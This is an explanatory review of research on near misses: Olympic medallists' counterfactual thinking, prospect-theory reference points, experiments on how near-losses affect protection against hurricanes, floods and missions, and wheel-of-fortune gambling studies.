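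Imagined alternatives are harder to identify as the cause in sports where the silver medallist has just lost a match and the bronze medallist has just won one. Scientific American's *Why Bronze Medalists Are Happier Than Silver Winners* describes a study of judo at the 2004 Athens Games by Matsumoto and Willingham. Right after the deciding match, 13 of 14 gold medallists and 18 of 26 bronze medallists smiled, but none of the silver medallists did. A judo player who has just lost a final has good reason to look unhappy without imagining a different result. Without such events, the 1992 data still show bronze medallists looking happier than silver medallists, but by a smaller margin.

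Expectations may also affect how medallists feel. Silver medallists are usually better athletes than bronze medallists, so more of them arrive hoping for gold. Medvec and colleagues had checked this using the predictions in *Sports Illustrated* and found no effect. But the magazine's 1992 predictions had a correlation of only 0.25 with who won silver and bronze, compared with 0.47 in 2000.

McGraw and colleagues repeated the study with footage from the 2000 Sydney Games and left out athletes who had just won a bronze-medal match or just lost a final. The 26 raters were students with no interest in sport. Their average happiness ratings were 7.9 for gold medallists, 6.6 for silver, 6.3 for bronze and 4.3 for athletes without a medal, so silver medallists looked slightly happier than bronze medallists. Athletes looked happier when they had done better than predicted. Bronze medallists whom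 nobody expected to win a medal looked happier than silver medallists who had been favourites for gold.

Mellers and colleagues had already put this idea into a formula, which they call decision affect theory. Leaving out a linear function that converts feelings into ratings on a scale, it is:

pleasure = u(outcome) + d[u(outcome) − u(expected)] × (1 − s)

Here u is how much a result is worth to the person, d turns the gap between the result and the expected result into elation or disappointment, and s is how likely the person thought the result was. Including s makes surprises count for more. An athlete who comes second after feeling sure of gold loses more from d than one who thought second was quite likely.

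McGraw and colleagues then tested the effect of expectations directly by giving 126 students a verbal test with cash prizes. A score in the top tenth paid $7, the next tenth $3 and the tenth below that $2, while anything lower paid nothing. The $3 winners had just missed a much larger prize, like silver medallists, and the $2 winners had only just won anything, like bronze medallists. The researchers made up the scores, and gave some students a false practice-test result to raise or lower their expectations. Students who got $2 after expecting nothing were happier than students who got $3 after expecting $7. Among students with no practice result, the $3 winners were happier than the $2 winners, in line with the amounts they won. If the prize boundaries had mattered more, the $2 winners would have been happier.

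Expectations cannot explain everything, though. Mr Crane and Mr Tees had the same expectations, so a theory based only on expectations would predict that they were equally upset. McGraw and colleagues accept that a close call can quickly override an athlete's expectations. They suggest, for example, that a silver medallist who loses by the smallest of margins probably feels worse even if she had not hoped to win.

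*Faster, higher, stronger… and happier?* (Dolan, Foy and colleagues, 2021) examined those margins. In the study, 756 people watched short clips of 113 British medallists at the London 2012 Olympics and Paralympics, with the medals and podium out of view, and rated how happy they looked. On average, silver and bronze medallists looked equally happy. But silver medallists looked happier than bronze medallists in events where the biggest gap was between first and second place, so that silver, bronze and fourth were relatively close together. This makes sense if a silver medallist who was far behind the winner thinks about how nearly she came third.

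*Without my Medal on my Mind*, an earlier version of the same research by Kudrna, Kavetsos and colleagues, gives the averages. On a scale from 0 to 10, silver medallists scored 6.06 if they were closer to gold than to bronze and 6.28 if they were closer to bronze, which is the direction the counterfactual account predicts. But bronze medallists who had narrowly beaten fourth place scored 5.90, less than the 6.20 of those who were closer to silver, although the account predicts that they would be the most relieved. Both differences could easily be chance, because the athletes' average ratings varied by about 1.3 points and each group had between 12 and 18 athletes.

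Studies of photographs disagree as well. In *Happiness and counterfactual thinking at the 2016 Summer Olympic Games* (2019), 20 students rated 468 podium photographs from Rio and saw little difference between silver and bronze medallists. In a separate set of 192 news quotations, however, silver medallists spoke more often about how things could have gone better. *Counterfactual Thinking and Facial Expressions Among Olympic Medalists* (2021) covers several Games and found that bronze medallists looked happier. *For many Olympic medalists, silver stings more than bronze*, an article by its researchers in The Conversation, reports that they used photographs of 413 athletes taken between 2000 and 2016 and found support for explanations based on both medal boundaries and athletes' expectations.

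The medallist studies support the claim that people who almost win think about winning. They are much weaker evidence that these thoughts make second place feel worse than third, since only some of the studies found this difference in happiness.

### Gains, losses and the reference point

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979, before they wrote about the two travellers. Its central idea is that people judge a result by how far it is above or below a reference point, usually what they have now. Losses also matter more to them than gains of the same size. In *Missed losses loom larger than missed gains* (2015), Wu, Van Dijk and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that wins £150 or loses £100. Most people turn it down, although on average it would make them money.

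In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the value of gains and losses from the choices of 25 graduate students. For a result x, measured from the reference point, the typical student's values were:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The 2.25 makes a loss count a little over twice as much as an equal gain. The exponent of 0.88 means that each extra pound matters slightly less than the one before, so a gain of £10 has a value of 7.6. This makes people cautious about gains, because a sure gain of £1 has a value of 1, while an even chance of gaining £2 or nothing has a value of only 0.92. It also makes them prefer to gamble with losses, because a sure loss of £1 has a value of −2.25, while an even chance of losing £2 or nothing has a value of −2.07.

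People also overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. By the 1992 estimates, a 1% chance of a prize counts as about 5.5%, a 1% chance of a loss counts as about 4%, and a 90% chance of a prize counts as only about 71%. The extra weight on small probabilities is why the same person might buy both a lottery ticket and an insurance policy.

Prospect theory has no rule for outcomes that almost happened, but Kahneman and Tversky suggested one in their work on the simulation heuristic. They wrote that people who feel regret or frustration seem to have a reference point above their real situation, as if they had averaged in possibilities that did not happen. The easier a possibility is to imagine, the more weight it gets. For example, if a player almost wins 10 and gives that possibility a weight of one tenth, her reference point rises from 0 to 1.

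Her outcome of 0 is now 1 below her reference point, so the near-win feels like −2.25. If she had almost lost 10, her reference point would have fallen to −1. An outcome of 0 would then be 1 above it, so the near-loss would feel like +1. On this version of the theory, the pain of a near-win is greater than the pleasure of a near-loss.

We can just as naturally leave the reference point at 0 and value the missed outcome separately. A missed gain of 10 is then worth 7.6, and an avoided loss of 10 is worth −17.1. The near-loss should now matter more than the near-win, because the loss the player avoided has a larger absolute value than the gain the player missed.

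The two versions of prospect theory make opposite predictions because both give losses extra weight but count different outcomes as the loss. If a player's reference point is the jackpot she missed, her actual result is a loss, so near-wins should affect her more. If her reference point is her actual result, the penalty she escaped is the loss, so near-losses should affect her more. Wu, Van Dijk and colleagues take the second view, and their measurements of sweat on players' fingers gave it modest support. A researcher who says that prospect theory explains near misses needs to say which version she means, because one of them would fit whichever kind of near miss turned out to be stronger.

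### The next bet and the next insurance bill

Only the version with a moving reference point makes a clear prediction about what people do next. Suppose someone offers the player a coin toss in which she can lose £1. The table shows how much she would need to be able to win before she accepted, using the 1992 values and treating the coin as a true 50% chance. It assumes that a near miss moves the reference point by £1 and that the point stays there until the toss.

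| Last outcome | Win needed to accept a possible £1 loss |
|---|---|
| Near-win | £0.88 |
| Near-loss | £1.20 |
| Full miss | £2.51 |

After a near-win, she feels £1 down and will accept a slightly unfair bet for a chance to break even, just as a racegoer might take a long shot on the last race to recover the day's losses. After a near-loss, she feels £1 up and wants better than even terms, so she is more cautious than after a near-win.

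However, she is less cautious after a near-loss than after a full miss, which is not what people usually take the theory to predict. A player who feels £1 up can lose £1 without feeling that she has lost anything. This only makes her less cautious about small bets. If the possible loss were £10, she would want to be able to win about £25 after either a near-loss or a full miss. So slightly larger bets after near-losses on a wheel would not rule out a moving reference point.

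Insurance is different because the householder is choosing between losses. Suppose she can pay 1 for a flood barrier or face an even chance of losing 2. With a reference point of 0, paying is worth −2.25 to her and taking the chance is worth −2.07, so she takes the chance. Now suppose a near-loss has lowered her reference point by 1. If she pays for the barrier, she ends up at her reference point, which is worth 0. If she doesn't, she has an even chance of ending up 1 above it or 1 below it, which is worth −0.63, so she should now buy the barrier.

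A moving reference point therefore predicts more protection after a near-loss. If people protect themselves less, as some of the experiments on storms and floods report, the most obvious explanation is that they perceive less risk. Suppose a householder can pay £1 to insure against a 1% chance of losing £100. Because she treats 1% as if it were about 4%, the theory predicts that she will buy the policy. If an escape makes her feel that the chance is only 0.2%, she won't, even though her reference point and her attitude to losses have not changed.

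This fits Dillon and colleagues' view that people still believe the official figure but feel differently about it. In prospect theory's terms, the householder still says 1% but gives it less weight. The theory can describe that change but doesn't explain why an escape would cause it.

There is also some evidence against the prediction about near-wins. After the pricing contest, Fernandez-Duque and Landers gave their students ten cards, nine of which paid $1 each while the other took away everything won so far. Each student decided how many cards to turn, turned them, and could then stop or risk one more. Of those who had actually lost the contest by a narrow margin, 78% stopped, compared with 50% of those who had lost by a wide margin. If a near-win shifts the reference point, the narrow losers should have stopped less often. Fernandez-Duque and Landers think that people who had just felt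 regret wanted to avoid feeling it again. But with only 18 people in one group and 16 in the other, the difference could be due to chance. The students had also won a few dollars by then, which may have put them back above their reference point.

A near miss might also shift the reference point only briefly. If the player treats each spin as a fresh start, she may be disappointed by the near-win and still bet exactly as she would have after a full miss. The table below shows what each theory predicts if the effect lasts until the next decision.

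| Explanation | Feeling | Perceived risk | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing oneself with the alternative | Regret after a near-win, relief after a near-loss | May fall after a near-loss, if relief feels like safety | Try again after a near-win, if effort seems to help; perhaps less protection after a near-loss |
| Imagining oneself in the alternative | Excitement after a near-win, fear after a near-loss | Both the prize and the disaster seem more likely | More betting after a near-win, more protection after a near-loss |
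| Reference point moves towards the missed outcome | Near-wins hurt more than near-losses please | No change | More risk after a near-win; more protection after a near-loss, but also more small bets than after a full miss |
| Missed outcome has its own value | Near-losses matter more than near-wins | No change | No clear prediction |
| Near-loss makes the danger seem smaller | Less worry | Falls | Less protection after a near-loss |

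## Experiments with described hazards: storms, floods and space missions

These explanations differ on whether a near-loss makes people more or less careful. The Georgetown researchers have tested this mainly by describing a hazard in writing. They tell some participants about an earlier near-loss, tell others nothing about it, and ask everyone what they would do next. The advantage over studying real survivors is that the researchers decide who hears about the near-loss. People who stayed home during the last hurricane may differ from those who left in other ways, such as having sturdier houses or less money for a hotel.

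### A spacecraft manager and a Mars rover

Dillon and Tinsley's first study described a project manager in charge of a space mission. In the version that Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2011, a manager named Chris is supervising the launch of an unmanned spacecraft. He is short of time, so he skips a peer review and does not investigate a possible design flaw. In one outcome, the launch goes smoothly and the spacecraft sends back its data. In the second, the flaw causes a problem soon after launch, but the sun happens to be in a position that lets the spacecraft keep transmitting. In the third, the same problem occurs, but the sun is in the wrong position and the mission fails.

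Students and NASA staff rated Chris similarly after the smooth launch and the near-loss, and significantly differently after the failure. The evidence instead supports rating the near-loss like the failure, and perhaps rating both below the smooth launch. In both cases the flaw caused a problem, so we know that Chris let a real defect through, whether or not the sun then saved the mission. Only after the smooth launch is it possible that nothing was wrong. According to Dillon and Tinsley, Chris and his organisation both miss a chance to learn if nobody holds him accountable.

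Participants who rate someone else's mission take no risk themselves. In the second set of studies, students ran a simulated rover, entering its daily operations on a computer and clicking buttons for more information. Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same data on failures, then gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near-losses. The instructions also set out payoffs, which gave the students some reason to take the task seriously.

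In the rover experiment described in the *Harvard Business Review* article, participants learned that there was a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, and that such a storm had a 40% chance of causing a catastrophic wheel failure. If they drove on, the chance of a failure was therefore 38%. Half of them also learned that the rover had driven through sandstorms before without harm. Three-quarters of this group drove on, compared with 13% of the others. Both groups could state the 40% figure.

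A difference of about 62 percentage points is very large for one piece of background information. But the comparison group heard nothing about the past, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the near-losses. Any good record might have encouraged people to drive. A third group could have read that the rover had driven successfully on calm days, which is no evidence of how it copes with storms. If that group had been just as willing to drive into the sandstorm, the result would still fit the idea that people treat near-losses as successes, but it would also mean that the closeness of the earlier escapes had made no difference.

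### Flood insurance and evacuation

The next experiments were about dangers to people's homes. In the first study by Dillon and colleagues, participants made a decision about flood insurance, and some had information about an earlier near-loss. *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*, a 2011 Newswise press release, reports that these participants chose less insurance than the others, and some chose none. The researchers found this among both the general public and specialists in risk and natural disasters.

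The specialists' results make ignorance a less likely explanation for the bias, because risk analysts know that a flood with a 1% chance each year can come two years running, which a member of the public may not know. The NASA staff's ratings of Chris are similar evidence, since the staff work in an organisation that reviews designs for flaws.

Buying less insurance can be reasonable. Suppose a policy costs £500 a year and covers a 1% chance of £40,000 of damage. The average loss is £400 a year, so a householder with plenty of savings might reasonably go without the policy, and one who couldn't afford the repairs might buy it. The evidence for a bias is therefore that two groups facing the same risk make different choices when they differ only in a piece of luck that didn't change the risk.

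In the second study, participants decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane. Dillon and colleagues also varied the stated probability of damage, and the near-loss still had a strong effect. Varying the probability was a useful precaution because an experiment with a single probability could miss the effect or measure it only where it is largest. Almost everyone stays if the danger is tiny and leaves if it is overwhelming, so a near-loss can change few decisions in either case.

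Newswise describes the participants as people who had "experienced" a near-loss, but the researchers had only told them about one. Someone who reads that a hurricane once missed her house has no memory of the storm. Living through it could reassure her more than reading about it, or it could frighten her.

### How small details change the lesson

The 2008 and 2011 experiments all found complacency after near-losses, but a near-loss can also make people more cautious, as when a driver skids on ice and then buys winter tyres. To explain both reactions, Tinsley and colleagues proposed that the effect of a near-loss depends on whether people see it as a disaster that did not happen (a resilient near miss) or as a disaster that almost happened (a vulnerable near miss).

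A small change to a story can switch between the two. Suppose a householder reads that three hurricanes have passed through her town without damaging her house. She will probably conclude that the house is fairly safe. If the story adds that a tree crushed her neighbour's empty car in the last hurricane, her own house is still undamaged, and still by luck, but she is more likely to wonder what would have happened if the tree had fallen the other way or her neighbour had been in the car.

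Tinsley and colleagues found that people who saw a near-loss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger of the next hazard and made riskier decisions, such as taking no precautions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect and encouraged people to protect themselves. Dillon attributes the difference to what people associate with the event. A near-loss that does no harm makes the hazard seem less threatening, while signs of harm make people feel vulnerable.

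The experiments covered a hurricane threatening a household, a Caribbean cruise during hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. The participants also differed in how much they knew about such hazards in real life.

Using three hazards helps to rule out explanations that apply only to one of them. A householder whose home has survived several hurricanes may think it stands on sheltered ground, and she may be right. A cruise passenger has little reason to feel protected by location, because the ship and the storm will both be somewhere else next year. She might trust the captain to avoid storms, but it would be a coincidence if two different beliefs produced the same pattern. The precautions differ too. A family that evacuates pays for petrol and a hotel, a passenger who cancels gives up a holiday, and an oil company that stops drilling may lose a great deal of money to protect a crew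 who had no say in the decision.

Oil drilling was a topical choice because in 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico had killed 11 workers and begun an enormous oil spill. In their 2011 article, Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen pointed out that dozens of wells in the Gulf had suffered minor blowouts over the previous two decades. Chance had helped to prevent explosions, for example because the wind was favourable or nobody was welding near the leak. An engineer could see these blowouts as proof that a well can survive a leak, or as leaks that would have exploded if there had been a spark.

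Reading about a vulnerable near miss, in which some harm is visible, could cancel the false reassurance of a resilient one, or it could make people more careful than if they had no information about the past. Suppose 60% of people with no such information would evacuate, but only 40% of those who read about a resilient near miss. If 60% of people who read about a vulnerable near miss evacuate, the detail about harm has only cancelled the false reassurance, whereas 75% would mean that it had also acted as a warning. In 2016 the Georgetown researchers reported a hurricane experiment with all three groups. People who read about a resilient near miss were less likely to protect themselves than either of the other groups. This is good evidence that resilient near misses reassure people, but it doesn't establish that vulnerable ones make people more careful than they would be with no information.

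The detail about harm is also hard to interpret. A crushed car makes the near-loss more vivid, but it is also evidence that hurricanes knock down trees on this street, so a careful person might raise her estimate of the danger. The neighbour also did lose a car, so for the street as a whole this was a small disaster rather than a near-loss. A cleaner test would keep the damage at zero and change only how close the hurricane came, for example ten miles from the town or a hundred. If people were more careful after reading the ten-mile version than the hundred-mile one, closeness alone would explain the difference.

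Outside an experiment, people have to interpret a near-loss for themselves. *Near-Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness* (Dillon, Tinsley and Burns, 2014) examined how people come to see an event as resilient or vulnerable, and how this affects their preparations. Again, people who saw the event as resilient made riskier decisions. But when people form their own interpretation, it is harder to be sure that it causes the decision. An anxious person may be more likely both to see a near-loss as a disaster that almost happened and to board up her windows.

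In *Public Response to a Near-Miss Nuclear Accident Scenario*, Cui, Rosoff and John (2018) described to 773 people a nuclear plant that loses coolant but avoids a serious accident. They varied what started the trouble (a software failure, a cyberattack or an earthquake), what stopped it (a fail-safe design, an expert or a coincidence), and whether uncertainty remained about a future leak. This made 18 versions, with about 43 people for each. An outside cause such as an earthquake produced more negative feelings, more perceived risk and a stronger intention to stay away than an internal cause such as a software failure. Uncertainty about a future leak had the same effects.

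A fail-safe design should be more reassuring than a coincidence. Yet Cui and colleagues single out only the effects of the cause and the uncertainty. If people really did pay little attention to whether luck or good design had saved the plant, they made the same mistake as the people who rated Chris.

### Some people are easier to reassure

The same near-miss story can reassure one reader and alarm another. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* (2017) treats this as a lasting difference between people and introduces the Near-Miss Appraisal Scale, a questionnaire to measure it. The researchers tested 21 questions on 298 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept the ten that worked best.

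To choose the questions, they used item response theory, which models how a person's answer depends on the trait behind it. "Polytomous" means that each question has more than two possible answers, such as a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In one common version of the theory, the probability that a person's answer reaches a given point on the scale is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

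Here θ is how strongly the person tends to see near-losses as warnings, b is the value of θ at which she has an even chance of reaching that point, and a is how sharply the question separates people. If a is 2, a person whose θ is one unit above b has an 88% chance of reaching the point and a person one unit below has a 12% chance, so the question distinguishes them well. If a is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, and the answer is much less informative about either of them.

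The researchers compared the scale with measures of risk taking and of locus of control, which is how much people feel they control what happens to them, and concluded that it measures something different from both. Scores also predicted how people responded to a story about a near-miss disaster. This is a fairly easy test, since the questions and the story are both about imagined near-losses. A harder test would check whether people with high scores buy more insurance after a real storm has missed them.

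If the trait is real, the average effect in an experiment depends partly on who takes part. A group of easily reassured people could show strong complacency, and a group of worriers could show none, even if both read the same story.

### Whether perceived risk or risk attitude changes

These choices could still reflect a change in people's general willingness to take risks rather than in how risky the situation looks to them. In 1995 Sim Sitkin and Laurie Weingart proposed that past successes and failures can change both.

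The Georgetown researchers tried to separate the two with mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. Suppose a near-loss story lowers the average rating of danger by 1 point on a seven-point scale and, among people who read the same story, those who rate the danger one point higher are 12 percentage points more likely to evacuate. Multiplying −1 by 12 gives an indirect effect of −12 percentage points. If the near-loss group is 20 points less likely to evacuate overall, perceived danger accounts for 12 of those points and the other eight are unexplained.

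Both numbers are estimates, so the researcher also needs to know whether their product could be due to chance. Michael Sobel published a common test in 1982:

z = ab / √(b²s_a² + a²s_b²)

In this formula, a is the effect of the story on perceived danger, b is the link between perceived danger and evacuating, and s_a and s_b are their standard errors, which measure how uncertain each estimate is. If the standard errors in the example are 0.25 and 3, z is −12 divided by 4.24, or about −2.8. Researchers usually require z to be below −1.96 or above 1.96, so this result would count as evidence of an indirect effect.

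Dillon and Tinsley's 2008 studies suggested that perceived risk was the cause. The 2016 hurricane experiment also measured risk propensity, a person's general readiness to take risks. Risk propensity was similar across the groups, so it can't explain why they chose differently.

That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because reading one story about a hurricane is unlikely to change whether someone sees herself as a risk-taker in general, even if it changes her attitude towards hurricanes. Researchers could test risk attitude more directly by offering participants a bet with fixed odds and payoffs straight after the story. If those who had read about a near-loss were no keener on the bet than other participants, a change in attitude would be a much less likely explanation.

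In the 2016 experiment, people who read about a near-loss with no obvious damage felt more optimistic in general, and this helped to explain why they took fewer precautions. Psychologists usually think of optimism as a fairly stable trait, so it is surprising that a few sentences about a hurricane changed it. Perhaps the story put people in a better mood, which affected their answers. Optimism and perceived risk are also hard to separate here, because people who expect things to go well tend to see less danger.

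Mediation analysis is also limited because researchers can't assign people to feel safe, as they can assign them to read about a near-loss. Someone might decide to stay because evacuating is a nuisance, then tell the researchers that the hurricane didn't seem very dangerous. The statistics would look much the same if she had decided to stay because she felt safe. The experiments with resilient and vulnerable near misses help a little, because in them researchers change something meant to alter the feeling of danger and then observe what people decide.

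People can see a danger as smaller because they think it is less likely or because they think it would do less harm. Dillon believes that near-losses mainly affect how bad people think the consequences would be. On this view, a woman whose house has survived several hurricanes may still expect another one, but she pictures a few missing roof tiles rather than a collapsed roof. Dillon and Tinsley had earlier suggested that the feeling of risk comes from associations with past events, while people work out a probability by following rules. That would explain why the feeling can change while their probability estimate stays the same.

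### Concrete thinking and neglected base rates

Another explanation gives probability a larger role. A base rate is how often something happens in general, such as the share of hurricanes that damage houses in an area. People neglect it when they give too much weight to the details of a single case. A near-loss has many such details, and most are about things turning out well.

Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, tested this idea in four studies. Construal level theory concerns how abstractly people think. For example, someone planning next year's holiday may think about rest and adventure, while someone leaving tomorrow thinks about what to pack. Kirshner expected concrete thinking to draw attention to the details of a near-loss and away from the base rate.

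In Kirshner's first study, people who tended to think more abstractly judged a project manager responsible for a near-loss more harshly. That was only a correlation, so in the second study Kirshner prompted people to think either abstractly or concretely. Those prompted to think concretely rated the manager more highly. In the third study, on personal decisions about natural disasters, Kirshner found evidence that people's neglect of the base rate explained the effect. In the fourth, Kirshner varied how distant in time the near-loss information was, which also affected people's decisions.

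This seems to conflict with the idea that people become afraid when they imagine a disaster in detail, because that is concrete thinking too. The effect may depend on which details they have. Someone who reads about Chris's near-loss can picture the data arriving safely, which is reassuring, while someone who reads about a crushed car can picture the tree coming down, which is alarming. In both cases, people focus on the details instead of the base rate. Kirshner's studies would then explain why people rely on the story, and the resilient and vulnerable readings would explain whether it reassures or alarms them.

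If Dillon is right that people underestimate the consequences, a warning should describe the damage. Kirshner's account, that they neglect the base rate, suggests that the warning should instead lead them to think about hurricanes in general, for example by having them consider what happened to all the houses in the county and not just to theirs.

### Failed attacks and fading alarm

A failed terrorist attack is harder to see as harmless than other near-losses because somebody intended it to be a disaster. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* (2014) reports one field study and two laboratory experiments on how people's reactions change over time. People worry more about similar attacks after a failed one, but the worry fades, as it does after successful attacks. It fades partly because they come to believe that the attempt was further from succeeding.

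The second change is hard to justify. If a bomb almost exploded in January, how close it came is still the same in June. Someone who has since learned that the detonator could never have worked should change her mind, but if she has learned nothing new, at least one of her two judgements was wrong.

Fear of terrorism in general faded more slowly than fear of the particular kind of attack, and further attempts revived it. Without other attacks for comparison, people struggled to judge how dangerous an attempt was or how close it had come to succeeding. People who know about different earlier attacks can therefore judge the same failed bomb differently.

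These results leave doubt about how long a vulnerable near miss keeps people careful. Participants in the written experiments usually make a decision soon after reading the story, while a householder may hear about a flood in March and renew her insurance in November. CREATE's *The Perception of Terrorist Events to Improve Risk Communication*, a summary of Dillon's work for a research centre on terrorism at the University of Southern California, qualifies the earlier findings by stating that seeing an event as a vulnerable near miss encourages precautions "at least initially".

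### Messages meant to offset the effect

The second experiment in the 2016 research tested whether messages about a hazard's risk could offset the influence of near-losses. Dillon advises communicators not to rely on costs and probabilities alone, because people with different histories will react differently to the same facts. She suggests giving people who have come through a resilient near miss extra information about possible harm. In the 2011 press release, the researchers went further, saying that people may need to be taught explicitly to counteract their gut feelings.

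Messages about terrorism sometimes aim to keep people from overreacting to an attack. CREATE's *Individuals' Responses to Near-Miss Events over Time* describes tests of a "risk inoculation" message, meant to get people to think analytically about the danger. Compared with people who also read the message, those who read only the news of an attack were more likely to postpone plans to attend a public event in the next few days and less likely to feel able to cope with terrorism. When the event was a near-loss, participants largely discounted both the event and the fact that people could have been hurt if not for luck.

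A message that calms people after an attack could therefore do harm after a near-loss, when many people are already too calm. If a town sends the same reassuring leaflet after every event, these people are likely to take fewer precautions. Analytical thinking should help after both kinds of event if it leads people back to the real probability.

Another approach is to state the probability over a longer period. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, a study of insurance decisions, examines the effect of showing people the chance of a loss over many years. A 1% chance of a flood each year is about a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years. The longer period makes the danger harder to dismiss, though it doesn't correct a mistaken belief about the last storm. The paper cites an official estimate that only 17% of the residents most affected by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had flood insurance,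 so coverage could rise a lot, even among people who have never had a near-loss.

### Whether participants believe the odds

The case for calling these reactions a bias depends on participants believing the stated probabilities, but a run of lucky escapes gives them reason to doubt those probabilities. A rover with a 40% chance of failing in each sandstorm would survive three in a row only 22% of the time.

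Suppose a participant thinks the 40% figure is right but allows that the true figure might be 10%. She then hears that the rover has survived three sandstorms. The table shows her estimate of the danger in the next one, updated using Bayes' rule.

| Initial confidence in the 40% figure | Estimated risk before | Estimated risk after three escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 40% |
| 95% | 38.5% | 35.5% |
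| 80% | 34% | 26.3% |
| 50% | 25% | 16.9% |

Even a sceptical participant should lower her estimate by less than ten points, but a change that small can reverse a decision. If she is willing to drive only when the risk is below 30%, she will stop at 34% and drive at 26%. When many people are close to their limit, a modest and reasonable change in their estimates could lead many of them to drive into the storm. The jump from 13% to 75% therefore doesn't by itself rule out learning.

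The better evidence is that both groups stated the risk as 40%, although a participant can repeat a number from the instructions without believing it. Researchers could check by letting participants bet on how often the rover fails in the simulation and paying them according to the result. Someone who thought the risk was 20% would then have a reason to reveal it.

Other experiments suggest that people use stated probabilities some of the time. In *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2015) ran an online experiment in which people chose over several periods whether to buy hurricane insurance. They told participants the probability and size of the loss, and said that neither would change. Although the participants had all the information they needed, only 63% of their choices were consistent with expected utility theory, the standard account of how a rational person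 weighs risks.

### Imagined storms and a small circle of researchers

Most of these choices are also hypothetical. Participants face neither the danger of staying at home through a hurricane nor the trouble of leaving. The comparison between groups is still valid if this makes every group equally more reckless or more careful, but not if near-losses have less influence when real money or safety is at stake. The payoffs in the rover experiment partly address this problem, but no student could lose anything comparable to a house.

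A written story also leaves out most of what people do when a storm is coming, such as watching the forecast for days and asking neighbours about their plans. Meyer, Broad and colleagues built Stormview, a web-based simulation that includes both, and describe it in *Dynamic Simulation as an Approach to Understanding Hurricane Risk Response* (2013). Participants follow an approaching hurricane through various media, hear neighbours' opinions and indicate when they would take precautions, while the researchers control what information they see. A simulation like this could show whether one paragraph about an old near-loss still matters when people have much else to think about.

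Dillon notes that people's precautions depend partly on what those around them do, and asks which view would prevail if some had seen a resilient near miss and others a vulnerable one. In the experiments described here, participants mostly decide alone. On a real street, a frightened family loading its car might persuade complacent neighbours to leave, or the neighbours might persuade the family to stay.

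A small group of researchers has produced much of this evidence. In 2023, Tinsley thanked Dillon, Madsen and Jennifer Logg, "without whom this underlying research would not have been possible". Researchers who know a subject well may design better experiments, but they may also reuse the same kinds of story and the same questions, along with any faults in them. No independent team appears to have directly replicated the 2008, 2011 or 2012 experiments through 2026. Kirshner, who is independent of the group, used similar stories, but he mainly compared abstract and concrete thinkers, which tests what strengthens the effect more than whether it exists.

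Heather Rosoff, Jinshu Cui and Richard John reported two experiments on computer security in 2013. In the second, they described all the consequences as losses, and people who had imagined a near-loss were less likely to choose the safer option than people who had imagined either a false alarm or losing data. This fits the Georgetown results. In the first experiment, however, when the researchers described the consequences as gains, a near-loss made people more likely to choose the safer option than no earlier experience did. This is the opposite of the effect in the rover experiment, which made the same comparison.

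## Wheel-of-fortune experiments: feelings of luck and the next bet

Wheel-of-fortune experiments avoid several problems of the written stories about storms and rovers. The player watches the near miss happen instead of reading about it, sees the odds on the wheel and usually has a little real money at stake. On the wheels described earlier, the player wins nothing whether the pointer stops beside the jackpot, beside the penalty or in the middle of a blank quarter, so differences in payout can't explain why she feels or bets differently afterwards. Each player spins many times, so researchers can compare her near-wins with her own full misses, and it matters less that some people call themselves lucky whatever happens.

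To get enough near misses, researchers have to decide in advance where the pointer will stop. In their 2017 experiment, Wu and colleagues put near misses 1.8 degrees from the boundary, which is half a percent of a full turn. A pointer that stopped at random would land outside the jackpot but within 1.8 degrees of it about once in 100 spins. The students saw ten near-wins and ten near-losses in 76 spins, but they won and lost about as often as they would on a fair wheel. Wu and colleagues, who also describe this session in their 2015 paper, report that no student suspected anything.

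### One spin, then roulette

Wohl and Enzle gave each player only one spin. In their first experiment, 30 students at the University of Alberta started with five tokens worth 20 cents each. The wheel had a 70-token jackpot and a section marked "Bankrupt". For some students the wheel slowed almost to a halt on Bankrupt and then moved into the next section, and for the others it slowed on the jackpot before moving on. The next section paid ten tokens in both cases, so everyone ended with 15 tokens.

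The students then chose how many tokens to bet on red or black at a roulette table. Those who had almost gone bankrupt bet 5.7 tokens on average, while those who had almost hit the jackpot bet 3.9. The first group also scored higher on a luck questionnaire with statements such as "Luck works in my favor".

This comparison can't show whether the near-loss raised bets or the near-win lowered them. Wohl and Enzle therefore ran a second experiment with 100 students and added a control group, whose wheel stopped suddenly in the middle of the ten-token section with the neighbouring sections hidden. The control group bet an average of 3.9 tokens. Students who had almost gone bankrupt bet 6.7, and those who had almost hit the jackpot bet 2.8, which was not reliably different from the control group. Near-losses produced most of the difference, raising the average bet a little under 60 cents above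 the control group's.

Wohl and Enzle found that people bet more after a near-loss than after a near-win. If a near miss moved the reference point, people should have bet most after a near-win, when they feel they have something to win back. Wohl and Enzle think people treat luck as a personal quality, something like a skill, and that a player who wishes the wheel past Bankrupt and sees it move feels that her luck has worked. In both experiments, people who felt luckier bet more, and the type of near miss no longer reliably predicted bets once the analysis accounted for how lucky people felt.

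However, the students filled in the luck questionnaire after choosing their bets. Someone who has just bet half her tokens may call herself lucky to justify the bet. Wohl and Enzle found the same difference in perceived luck in a separate experiment without the bet, so near misses probably do affect how lucky people feel. It is less certain that this feeling caused the larger bets.

### Lucky and unlucky ways to win nothing

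In 2014, Wu and colleagues had 45 Cambridge students spin the eight-segment wheel 120 times and rate their luck after each spin, from 1 (extremely unlucky) to 9 (extremely lucky). The average rating was 4.65 after near-wins, 4.95 after full misses and 5.24 after near-losses. Near-wins therefore lowered the ratings slightly and near-losses raised them slightly, compared with averages of 6.88 after real wins and 2.62 after real losses.

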